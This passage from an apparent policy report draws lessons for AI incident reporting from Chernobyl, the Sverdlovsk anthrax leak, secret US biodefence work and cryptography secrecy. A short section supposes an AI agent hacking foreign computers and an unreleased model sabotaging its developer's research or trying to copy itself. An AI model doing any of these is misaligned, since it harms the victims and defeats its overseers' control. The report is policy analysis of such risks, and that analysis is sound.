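- **26 April.** The energy ministry's first report said that the fire was out by 03:30 and that there was no need to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019).
- **27 April.** Leaders in Moscow realised that the accident was much worse, and the authorities evacuated Pripyat. Late that day, as Snihs (1996), in *Contamination and Radiation Exposure*, records, the radioactivity reached the Nordic countries.
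- **28 April, about 09:00 in Sweden.** Technicians at the Forsmark nuclear plant noticed abnormal signals on their computers, according to Greenwald (1986), in *Deadly Meltdown*. Radiation monitors at the gate sounded as workers left after crossing open ground. The plant first suspected a leak of its own and sent most of its staff away.
- **About 13:00.** Swedish defence scientists reported that a reactor had had an accident, probably in the western Soviet Union.
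- **Afternoon.** Sweden's embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet authorities about an accident, and they denied it, according to the Kyiv Post.
- **Evening.** Soviet television announced an accident at Chernobyl in a few sentences, without saying how much radioactivity had escaped.

The Politburo had met that day. According to the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, reminded his colleagues that "only a small circle of people" knew. The prime minister reported that the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius, in Lithuania, the day before. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted a statement issued quickly, and nobody objected. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime former ambassador to Washington, added that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted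 wording that would not cause panic.

The minutes do not mention Sweden, so the Politburo may have decided to speak before anyone in Moscow knew of the Swedish measurements. But the leaders already expected other countries to find out, which must have made silence less attractive. The denials to Sweden's embassy may mean that officials were still lying after the decision, or that those who answered had not heard about it.

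### Why concealment failed, and what stayed hidden

Sweden could identify the accident without Soviet help because its defence research institute already ran a network of sensitive air samplers to check whether other countries were testing nuclear weapons. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how the institute analysed a fresh sample from Stockholm shortly after midday. A reactor and a bomb produce different mixtures of radioactive substances, and the ratios in the sample showed that it had come from a reactor. The weather service had calculated that morning that the air had passed over Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics, which ruled out Sweden's own plants. After less than an hour of analysis, five Soviet sites remained as candidates, including Chernobyl.

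*Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) describes a memo to the CIA's director with a timeline showing that the agency learned of the accident on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement. Unlike the CIA after Kyshtym, Sweden had no informants to protect, and its neighbours could repeat the measurements. Finland and Denmark confirmed raised radiation the same day.

The measurements also let Sweden protect its own people. The authorities told farmers in contaminated areas to keep milk cows indoors, and radioactive iodine in dairy milk stayed well below the official limit. But the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection admitted that the public was not always happy with the information, and pharmacies sold more iodine pills even though officials repeatedly said that nobody needed them. Gromyko had reason to worry about public anxiety, but the Swedish experience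 suggests that a government can manage it while telling people what it knows.

Soviet citizens fared much worse. At the Politburo meeting on 3 July, Gorbachev asked why word of the cloud had first come from the Swedes. The head of the weather service replied that he had promptly informed the Ukrainian government. The party leader of neighbouring Belarus, which had received the heaviest fallout, said his republic had not received the information. By 2005, doctors in the affected parts of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who had been children or teenagers in 1986. Radioactive iodine, much of it in milk, probably caused a large share of them.

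Foreign instruments could measure the fallout but could not show what was happening in Soviet hospitals. The National Security Archive quotes secret minutes recording 10,198 people in hospital on 12 May. The journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya, who copied these minutes in 1991, points out that the health ministry had just raised the permitted radiation dose tenfold and that mass discharges soon followed. She infers that the new limits explain the discharges. Her explanation is plausible, though many of the patients may have been under observation and never seriously ill.

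Secrecy also made true statements hard to believe. The Soviet government said that two people had died, which was the correct number for the first day, but according to a US memo, the whole intelligence community found this figure "preposterous".

The cause of the accident stayed hidden longest. By 3 July the Politburo had heard that lowering the control rods could at first speed up the reaction, and that RBMK reactors would be "ostracized" in any international inspection. In August, Soviet experts spent days explaining the accident to the IAEA in Vienna. They disclosed that steam could speed up the reaction, but they left out the flaw in the rods and blamed an extremely improbable series of violations by the staff. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible and largely repeated it. Western analysts then noticed that the numbers did not quite fit and independently suggested the rod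 effect. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987, but the IAEA did not revise its conclusions until 1992. A former Soviet regulator told Nuclear Engineering International that in 1989 he had raised evidence against the Vienna account with the head of the regulatory agency.

In one respect this secrecy did less harm than the silence after Leningrad, because the Soviet Union began modifying its other RBMKs within weeks. But it left the operators with nearly all the blame, and it misled the foreign experts whose advice the Soviet Union had asked for.

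### A treaty in five months

Governments had earlier work to build on. European states had been signing bilateral agreements on nuclear notification since 1977, and the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on mutual emergency assistance in 1984 and on reportable events in 1985.

In early May 1986 the leaders of seven large industrial democracies asked the Soviet Union to explain the accident and urged wider sharing of information. According to the IAEA, the Soviet government said it was willing to provide information when the agency's director general, Hans Blix, was in Moscow on 9 May. Five days later Gorbachev spoke about the accident on television and proposed an international early-warning system. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to have experts draft two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. The experts finished in August, and a special session of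 the IAEA's member states adopted both texts on 26 September. The notification treaty needed only three states to enter into force, and did so on 27 October. The OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* puts the number of parties at 136, including a few international organisations.

### What states must report

The treaty's terms are short enough to go through one by one, using the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

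The duty to report applies if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The treaty sets no numerical threshold, so the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether the duty applies. An accident that harms only a country's own people does not have to be reported. The Soviet Union would probably not have had to report the Kyshtym explosion, whose known fallout landed on Soviet territory.

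Under the treaty, the state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply what it knows about the release, the weather, its measurements and the protective steps it is taking. It must also give the assumed or established cause, but only as far as the cause is relevant to radioactivity crossing the border. A government could arguably comply without disclosing a design flaw like the one in Chernobyl's control rods.

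The treaty lets recipients use reported information freely unless the reporting state provides it in confidence. This exception may encourage a reluctant state to say more, but it also means that a report to the IAEA does not guarantee a public warning.

The treaty covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", whether it belongs to a company or a navy, so submarine reactors are included. This was a significant concession by states that normally reveal very little about their submarines.

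**Nuclear weapons.** The treaty's list of facilities and activities omits nuclear weapons, so accidents with them fall under a separate article, under which states "may" notify. The nuclear powers did not want a binding duty. A notice has to give the exact location where appropriate, and several of these governments refused as a matter of policy to say whether a particular ship or aircraft carried nuclear weapons. An early announcement could also help a rival or a thief find a lost bomb. All five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily, but each decides when to do so.

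The treaty has no inspectors and no penalties. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but they can opt out of both when they join. These weak terms probably helped governments agree so quickly.

### Late and silent states since 1986

Serious accidents with effects across borders have been rare, so there is little evidence on how well the treaty works. Japan was in contact with the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but this was an easy test because the world was watching the accident on television. A few weeks later the plant's operator released about 11,500 tonnes of mildly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it beforehand. Japan did not expect the water to harm other countries. The two governments in effect disagreed about how much contamination is significant, which the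 treaty does not define.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from used reactor fuel. No state reported an accident. French and German scientists traced it to the region around the southern Urals, and a large international group of researchers concluded in 2019 that the most likely source was Mayak, the plant behind the Kyshtym accident. Russia has always denied this. The concentrations in the rest of Europe were far too low to hurt anyone, so even if the scientists are right, Russia could argue that it had no duty to report.

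In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian navy test range on the White Sea killed five employees of the state nuclear company and briefly raised radiation in a nearby city. US officials said the explosion involved the reactor of an experimental nuclear-powered missile. Over the following days, several Russian stations in the global network that monitors the nuclear test ban stopped sending data. The station operators blamed communication problems, and Russia said sending the data was voluntary. Nobody outside Russia has proved that it cut the stations off on purpose. Still, a state controls the instruments on its own territory, and a small release may never reach instruments elsewhere.

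### How much did the accident cause the treaty?

Chernobyl was almost certainly why governments adopted a binding treaty in 1986. The IAEA's guidelines already contained many of the treaty's ideas, but without the accident they might have remained voluntary for years. The guidelines help explain why the treaty was completed so quickly, because experts can turn an existing text into a treaty far faster than they can write one from scratch.

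Two earlier accidents suggest that an accident alone would not have been enough to produce a treaty. The Kyshtym explosion led to none, because the Soviet Union denied it and other governments had little proof. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 was public almost from the start, but it did no serious harm abroad, and the international response consisted mostly of guidelines. After Chernobyl, many governments had contaminated fields in their own countries and could prove where the contamination had come from, with evidence the Soviet Union could not dispute.

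The effect of Soviet reform is harder to judge. Gorbachev had been in power for a year and was already promising more openness, and his support for a warning system made the negotiations easier. A more rigid leader might have refused to sign. But Gorbachev's government was still hiding a great deal. A KGB document of 8 July, in the Wilson Center's digital archive (1986), lists the information about Chernobyl that officials should classify, and experts were drafting the treaty that same month. The Soviet leadership also had a selfish reason to cooperate, because it could no longer deny the accident and needed to repair its reputation. Reform probably made Soviet support quicker and warmer, but the undeniable evidence of the accident seems to have mattered more.

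### Would an AI incident leave traces abroad?

Some AI incidents would leave evidence in other countries. An AI agent that broke into foreign computers would leave its victims with records of its connections, altered files and perhaps copies of its code. Security companies and cloud providers already look for such traces for commercial reasons, much as Sweden was already sampling its air for signs of bomb tests before the Chernobyl accident.

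These traces would be easier to dispute than fallout. An attacker can delete or forge digital records and route an attack through computers in a third country, but the Soviet government could not change the wind patterns that showed where the fallout had come from. Even good evidence about the source might not show whether the agent had acted on its own or a person had told it to attack. The records that could settle this, such as the model's instructions and its written reasoning, would probably be on the developer's computers. Foreign investigators would then be in the same position as the experts in Vienna, who knew that the reactor had exploded but had to rely on the Soviet government to explain why.

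Many serious AI incidents and most findings would leave no trace abroad. If an unreleased model sabotaged its developer's research or tried to copy itself and failed, everything might happen inside one company's network. Other governments would learn of such events only through a leak, a spy or a voluntary report. A channel for AI incidents between the United States and China would therefore have to work without the outside evidence that made Chernobyl so hard to deny.

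## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and secret biodefence research

In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. No spores are known to have reached another country, so foreign governments had no measurements like those that exposed the Chernobyl accident. Until it collapsed in 1991, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The leak mattered abroad because it suggested that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. In 2001 reporters revealed that the United States had secretly built a model germ bomb and a small germ factory, which raised milder suspicions that it too was breaking the treaty. The American work was probably defensive, but outsiders had no good way to check.

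### The tainted-meat story

Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores, and infection through the gut or lungs is usually fatal without treatment. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) dates the first illness to 4 April and the laboratory confirmation to 11 April. Health officials set aside part of a city hospital, gave antibiotics to patients' households and offered a vaccine to 59,000 people, about 80% of whom took at least one dose. Posters and newspapers warned residents about uninspected meat and sick animals, and the KGB confiscated the medical records.

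This response was vigorous but aimed at the wrong cause. Inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness, so people who had been downwind of the laboratory needed antibiotics even if nobody in their household was sick. At least 41 of the 66 deaths listed in the study occurred after 11 April. Doctors who knew where the spores had come from could probably have prevented some of them.

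### American accusations and scientific doubts

Word of the outbreak came from Soviet emigrants. According to Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001), a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt first reported a germ accident in October 1979. A few months later, it added that an explosion at a secret military site near Sverdlovsk had killed about a thousand people. US analysts then reviewed satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a base they already suspected of biological weapons work.

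In March 1980 the US embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation, and leaks from the White House made the accusation public before the Soviet government had replied. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's classified *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* judged that the base had held more of the agent than peaceful work would need, and that it very probably still had an active weapons programme. It cited Soviet silence as part of the evidence, because officials usually announced natural epidemics. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but thought the evidence of current production was inadequate.

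Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. Doctors who had managed the outbreak gave a much fuller version on a lecture tour of the United States in April 1988. They said that a plant had failed to sterilise a batch of bone meal, that farmers had fed it to their animals, and that private sellers had sold the meat. They counted 96 cases and 64 deaths. Their explanation was false, but their death toll was nearly right and far more accurate than the thousand deaths reported in the emigrant press.

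Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported the ban on biological weapons, had doubted the CIA's evidence when the agency asked him to review it in 1980. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called the Soviet doctors' account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. The region had a long history of anthrax in livestock, and the doctors showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. An American scientist who was living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The timing also seemed wrong for a leak, because people had fallen ill over about six weeks, while inhaled anthrax was usually thought to cause symptoms within two to six days. To explain the later cases, US analysts had to suppose that those victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the cloud.

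Meselson was wrong, but American secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. He had seen some of the intelligence as a government consultant, but most scientists could see none of it because it was still largely classified in 1988. The Soviet doctors had shown their slides to more than 200 scientists and officials and answered their questions. The US government had also damaged its own credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge that later investigations failed to support. Scientists therefore had some reason to trust the detailed public account over the classified evidence.

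### How the 1994 study found the source

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson finally got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk. He took a team there in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The hospital records were gone, so the team pieced together a list of patients from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate their families. The team checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and the notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. It also interviewed relatives, friends and survivors. The final table lists 77 patients, 66 of whom died.

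The autopsies had already shown that the victims inhaled the spores. To find out where, Meselson and colleagues worked through four kinds of evidence.

1. **Victims' locations.** The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it.
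2. **The date.** Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first patient fell ill two days later, so the exposure must have happened in between.
3. **The wind.** The city's airport had recorded the wind every three hours. In the days between the first class and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, when it came from the north for most of the day. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the readings showed a wind from that direction.
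4. **Animal deaths.** Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages south of the city. All six lay on the line of the strip, up to 50 km from the base.

Tainted meat could hardly have produced this pattern, since it would not have been distributed in a straight line downwind. The team also addressed why people fell ill over such a long period. If everyone had inhaled spores on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had found delays of up to about 90 days, but few people remembered them in 1980.

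The study could not show what the laboratory had been doing. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount consistent with vaccine research. US analysts thought pounds must have escaped. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American germ weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, said that Compound 19 had made anthrax on an industrial scale. According to Wampler and Blanton, people involved in the programme later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent of the anthrax plant. That makes the American view of the site more likely, but the leak could still have been small.

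### Yeltsin's admission

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush privately that the accident had happened at a biological weapons facility. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause". He promised pensions to the victims' families and banned the weapons programme. But he gave no details, and the head of his disarmament committee soon said he doubted that the infection had come from the base. In 1998 a Russian general was still dismissing the story. The 1994 study therefore remained important after the admission, because its evidence did not depend on Russian officials' statements.

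Soviet documents from the last years of the cover-up show how the lie about the outbreak came to protect the lie about the weapons programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a foreign ministry proposal of January 1990 to tell the West that the outbreak was under investigation and to exchange some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down. By then a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected and was telling British officials about an enormous hidden programme. Britain and the United States protested privately in May, but in August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still said his country had no such weapons. The private talks did lead to visits in January 1991 by Western experts, who came away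 more suspicious.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have and help nobody else to get them (United Nations, 2025). The ban covers germs and toxins whose type or quantity has no protective or other peaceful justification, as well as weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but the treaty does not specify how much is too much or which research counts as defensive. The dispute over milligrams and pounds mattered because showing that the spores came from Compound 19 was not enough to show that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

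The treaty has no inspection system. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Moscow had long refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. The United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had limited military use, was willing to accept a ban that nobody could enforce. Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

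The suspicion about Sverdlovsk did not destroy the treaty, but it left the parties with an accusation they had no agreed way to settle. In September 1986 they adopted four confidence-building measures, which are declarations that states exchange to show that they are keeping an agreement. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) lists them:

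- details of high-security laboratories and others doing work related to the treaty;
- reports of disease outbreaks that seem unusual in type, place or timing;
- information on the publication of relevant research;
- information on contacts between scientists.

The request for reports of unusual outbreaks closely fits the Sverdlovsk accident, so the drafters very likely had it in mind, along with wider doubts about Soviet compliance. In 1991 the parties added declarations of biodefence programmes and past weapons work.

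The first round of declarations, in 1987, showed the system's value and its weakness. The Soviet Union publicly acknowledged the Sverdlovsk base for the first time, but nobody could check its claim that the base studied the spread of diseases and held no pathogens. Meselson took the declaration as a hopeful sign and suggested that mutual visits might settle concerns about the base's current work. Soviet officials were meanwhile hiding a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

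Participation has grown slowly. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), 113 of the 189 parties submitted declarations in 2024, and diplomats broadly agree that the forms are not detailed enough to show whether a state is complying. Many states also restrict access to their declarations. A working group has been negotiating stronger measures, including on verification, and its last session is due to begin on 7 December 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the group had provisionally agreed 93.5% of its draft report by late August. The points still in dispute include whether any verification would be legally binding.

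### Three secret American projects

The United States also did undeclared biodefence research. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) revealed three projects in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, published in the *New York Times* on 4 September 2001. The government had not listed them in its annual declarations to the other treaty parties, although the forms had covered biodefence programmes since 1991.

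| Project | Agency | Work | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | Built and tested a model of a small Soviet germ bomb | Learn how well the bomb would spread germs |
| Bacchus | Pentagon | Built a germ factory in Nevada from parts on open sale | Learn how easily terrorists could do the same |
| Jefferson | Defence Intelligence Agency | Planned to make a modified strain of anthrax | Learn whether the US vaccine would stop it |

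Each project followed from a specific worry. The CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy the Soviet bomb, and it built a model only after its spies had failed to obtain a real one. The model had no fuse, and the CIA tested it with harmless substances that behaved like germs. The Nevada factory also produced only harmless substitutes. The anthrax project was a response to Russian scientists who had described in print a strain that defeated Russia's vaccine in hamsters. US officials had repeatedly asked Russia for a sample and never received one, and the project had not yet made the strain.

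Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that the treaty allows work on both germs and munitions if the aim is to protect people. On this reading, the model bomb was lawful because nobody had designed it for hostile use. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the work had gone through legal reviews and briefings to Congress.

Critics replied that the treaty, which expressly allows germs for protective purposes, makes no such exception for weapons. One State Department official therefore argued that even a partial model of a germ bomb was forbidden. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation" of the treaty (Brugger 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*). James Leonard, who had led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the research "foolish, but not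 illegal".

The case against Clear Vision seems the strongest because the project involved a weapon design. But the model had no fuse and a harmless filling, which makes it hard to call a weapon. The legal question was close enough that government experts could not agree on it after the tests ended in 2000.

### The rejected verification protocol

Six weeks before the article appeared, the United States had rejected a protocol to the treaty that would have required states to declare certain biodefence sites and open them to international visits. One likely site was the Ohio laboratory of Battelle, the contractor that had tested the model bomb and was due to make the modified anthrax. States had been negotiating the protocol since 1995, and by July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 taking part supported the chairman's draft as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando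 and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*.

The American negotiator gave a serious technical case for refusing the protocol. Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, pointed out that thousands or tens of thousands of facilities in the US alone could be relevant to the treaty. Inspectors would see only a small, almost random sample of facilities, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Their visits could expose the commercial or defence secrets of innocent laboratories, and guilty ones could still hide their work. Mahley also complained that some states wanted to use the protocol to abolish export controls on sensitive biological technology, so the talks might have failed even with American support.

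The visits to Soviet laboratories in 1991 suggest that he was too pessimistic about inspection. Experts who had little access and met constant evasion still learned something. But Pasechnik had told them what to look for, and inspectors making random visits would have had no such help. Leonard told Congress in July 2001 that the protocol, though clearly imperfect, would improve American security.

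Nobody outside the government can say how much the secret projects influenced the decision. Administration officials told the *New York Times* that protecting such work was a significant reason for the decision, but the Pentagon spokeswoman said it had "absolutely not" been a factor. Her denial is hard to accept in full because Mahley's statement cited, in general terms, the danger to biodefence secrets. The other negotiating states had to judge his arguments without knowing what work the United States was keeping secret.

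### Why secrecy makes defensive work look like a violation

To test a vaccine against a new strain of anthrax, a scientist has to make the strain, as an attacker would. The two differ in their purpose, in how much they make and in what they do with it, and an outsider can judge these only from documents, budgets and visits. If the government withholds them, a foreign intelligence service sees a laboratory growing a more dangerous germ and a state that did not declare it. The service then treats the concealment as further evidence of guilt, as US analysts treated Soviet silence in 1980.

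Some American officials told the *New York Times* that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had worked on a germ bomb, a germ factory and stronger anthrax at the same time. A European official told Brugger that the revelations would make it easier for other countries to pass off questionable work as biodefence. Alibek later said that during the Cold War he and his Soviet colleagues had assumed the United States was secretly continuing the weapons programme it had renounced in 1969, and that this belief helped them justify their own.

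The American projects did little visible diplomatic damage. European governments stayed publicly silent, and the terrorist attacks of 11 September, a week after the article, soon made biodefence look more necessary. Leonard also thought that arguable violations seldom become major disputes unless some state has another reason to pursue them. Rival states, however, are likely to have such a reason.

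AI research has a similar ambiguity. A government that trains a model to break into power grids so it can learn how to defend them has also built a tool for attacking them. The NSA both protects US networks and spies on foreign ones. If a foreign government learned only that the agency was secretly testing a model's cyberattack capabilities, it would have little reason to assume the test was defensive.

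### The case for keeping vulnerability studies secret

If the modified anthrax had defeated the American vaccine, an enemy who learned this would have known which strain to make, while the Pentagon might have needed years to develop a better vaccine and give it to soldiers. The Russian scientists' article had already described the strain, so the dangerous secret would have been its effect on the American vaccine. The Nevada factory raised a similar problem. It was apparently built partly to find out whether intelligence agencies could detect a small germ plant, and publishing the answer would have shown terrorists what to conceal. Officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations feared that open declarations would give adversaries a "road map" to the country's worst weaknesses, and the same fear arose later in the dispute over bird flu research papers.

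This is a strong argument for hiding results but a weaker one for hiding a project's existence. The United States could have declared that it was testing its vaccine against modified strains and had built a small plant that made only harmless substitutes, while classifying what it learned. Leonard went further, arguing that such experiments should be open to scientists and the public because openness was important evidence of a "clean heart". Even a short declaration carries some risk, since naming a strain reveals what the government is worried about. But most adversaries would already have guessed that the Pentagon was testing a vaccine it was giving to millions of soldiers.

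Secrecy inside the government is harder to defend, because telling a few cleared officials would have revealed nothing to an enemy. According to Miller and colleagues, the Pentagon did not report the Nevada factory to the White House, and nobody briefed President Clinton on the projects, although he took a strong interest in germ weapons. A former senior official in the Clinton White House conceded that someone should have been responsible for checking whether the projects, taken together, were consistent with the treaty.

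## Government attempts to restrict civilian research findings

A government can keep its own discoveries secret, but researchers elsewhere may make the same discoveries and want to publish them. This happened repeatedly in cryptography from the 1970s on, with the hydrogen bomb in 1979, and with bird flu in 2011. These disputes were about findings alone and did not arise from accidents.

### The attack that IBM and the NSA kept to themselves

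In the early 1970s, IBM designed a cipher to protect messages between a bank's cash machines and its central computer. The NSA gave technical advice on the design, which became a US national standard in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team, gave those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He explained that publishing them earlier would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking many ciphers.

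In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages, with the same chosen difference between the messages in each pair. DES repeatedly combines the message with a secret key and then replaces small groups of bits using fixed tables. Combining two messages *m* and *m′* with the same key *k* leaves the difference between them unchanged, because (*m* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m′* ⊕ *k*) = *m* ⊕ *m′*, where ⊕ marks the bits in which two strings differ. The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key. The tables change the difference, but a badly chosen table turns a given difference into one particular result far more often than chance would. When a pair of encrypted messages shows the expected pattern, the attacker can work out parts of the key.

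IBM chose its tables to make such patterns rare. One rule allowed at most eight of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference to produce the same output difference. As a result, the attack on DES needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, far more than anyone could realistically get a target machine to encrypt.

IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Academic researchers found parts of the attack in the late 1980s, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented it in August 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1991) noted how much the strength of DES depended on its unpublished design rules. The head start was about 16 years, and Coppersmith writes that it protected the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. Presumably the NSA could use the attack on foreign ciphers, but the public record does not show whether it did.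 DES users lost nothing, because DES already included a defence against the attack.

The Japanese telephone company NTT was less lucky with its cipher FEAL. Academics soon broke versions of it using ideas related to differential cryptanalysis. Secrecy also made people suspect that the NSA had put a hidden weakness in DES. In 1979 the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, publicly called the charge of tampering "totally false". The suspicion was partly unfair, because the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that some of the NSA's changes seem to have made DES stronger against differential cryptanalysis. But according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in Stanford's alumni magazine, declassified documents show that the agency also asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. Removing eight bits left an attacker with 1/256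 as many keys to try. In 1998 a civil-liberties group built a machine that found a DES key in under three days by trying one key after another.

### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing keys was hard for armies. In 1970 James Ellis, a cryptographer at Britain's eavesdropping agency GCHQ, proved that sharing a key beforehand was unnecessary in principle. Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* describes how his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient picks two large primes, *P* and *Q*, and gives out only their product, *N*. The sender turns a message *M* into the remainder when *M*<sup>*N*</sup> is divided by *N*. An eavesdropper who knows *N* and the whole procedure still needs *P* and *Q* to reverse it, and nobody knew a fast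 way to recover them from a large *N*. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a method that lets two people agree on a key over an open line.

GCHQ kept all of this secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea in 1976, along with a method almost identical to Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published RSA, which closely resembles Cocks's method. GCHQ had the general idea about six years before Diffie and Hellman published it, and Cocks's method about three and a half years before RSA was published.

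GCHQ seems to have gained little from public-key encryption. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency had the mathematics but missed its significance. Soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, but businesses and private citizens do so constantly. GCHQ also failed to think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Hannigan (2016), a later director of the agency, said in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech at MIT, that the method was also expensive to run on early computers. He admitted that GCHQ had not been "instinctively keen to share with academia". If academics had not found the method independently, secure online shopping and banking might have come much later.

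Ellis wrote his history in 1987, a decade after the methods became public, but GCHQ kept it internal until December 1997. He defended the profession's secrecy by arguing that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it. That is a good reason to hide a new method, but a weak one for hiding who first thought of a method that is already public.

### Secrecy orders on civilian inventors

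The public discoveries alarmed the NSA. In July 1977 an agency employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society about to host talks by Hellman's group. He warned that discussing cryptography in public might break arms export law. Inman said Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed. The talks went ahead that October, but Hellman spoke in place of his two students because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend in court.

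The government then turned to secrecy orders. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two cases. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office told him that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The letter included no reasons and no instructions for appealing. Three engineers in Seattle, including Carl Nicolai, received an order covering a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both cases caused an outcry in the press, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

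The NSA was divided over the scrambler. A reader's comment on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an internal agency history of the episode. The divisions responsible for research and protecting US communications both opposed the secrecy order. One official pointed out that it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. The division that intercepted foreign messages wanted the order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". He was probably wrong about this invention, but the agency had to decide without knowing who might buy it.

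Most inventors under secrecy orders got no such attention. According to a US House report, between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force at any time in the two decades after 1958. Until March 1979, a provision meant for a national emergency let agencies keep orders in force without review.

### Inman's bill and the voluntary review scheme

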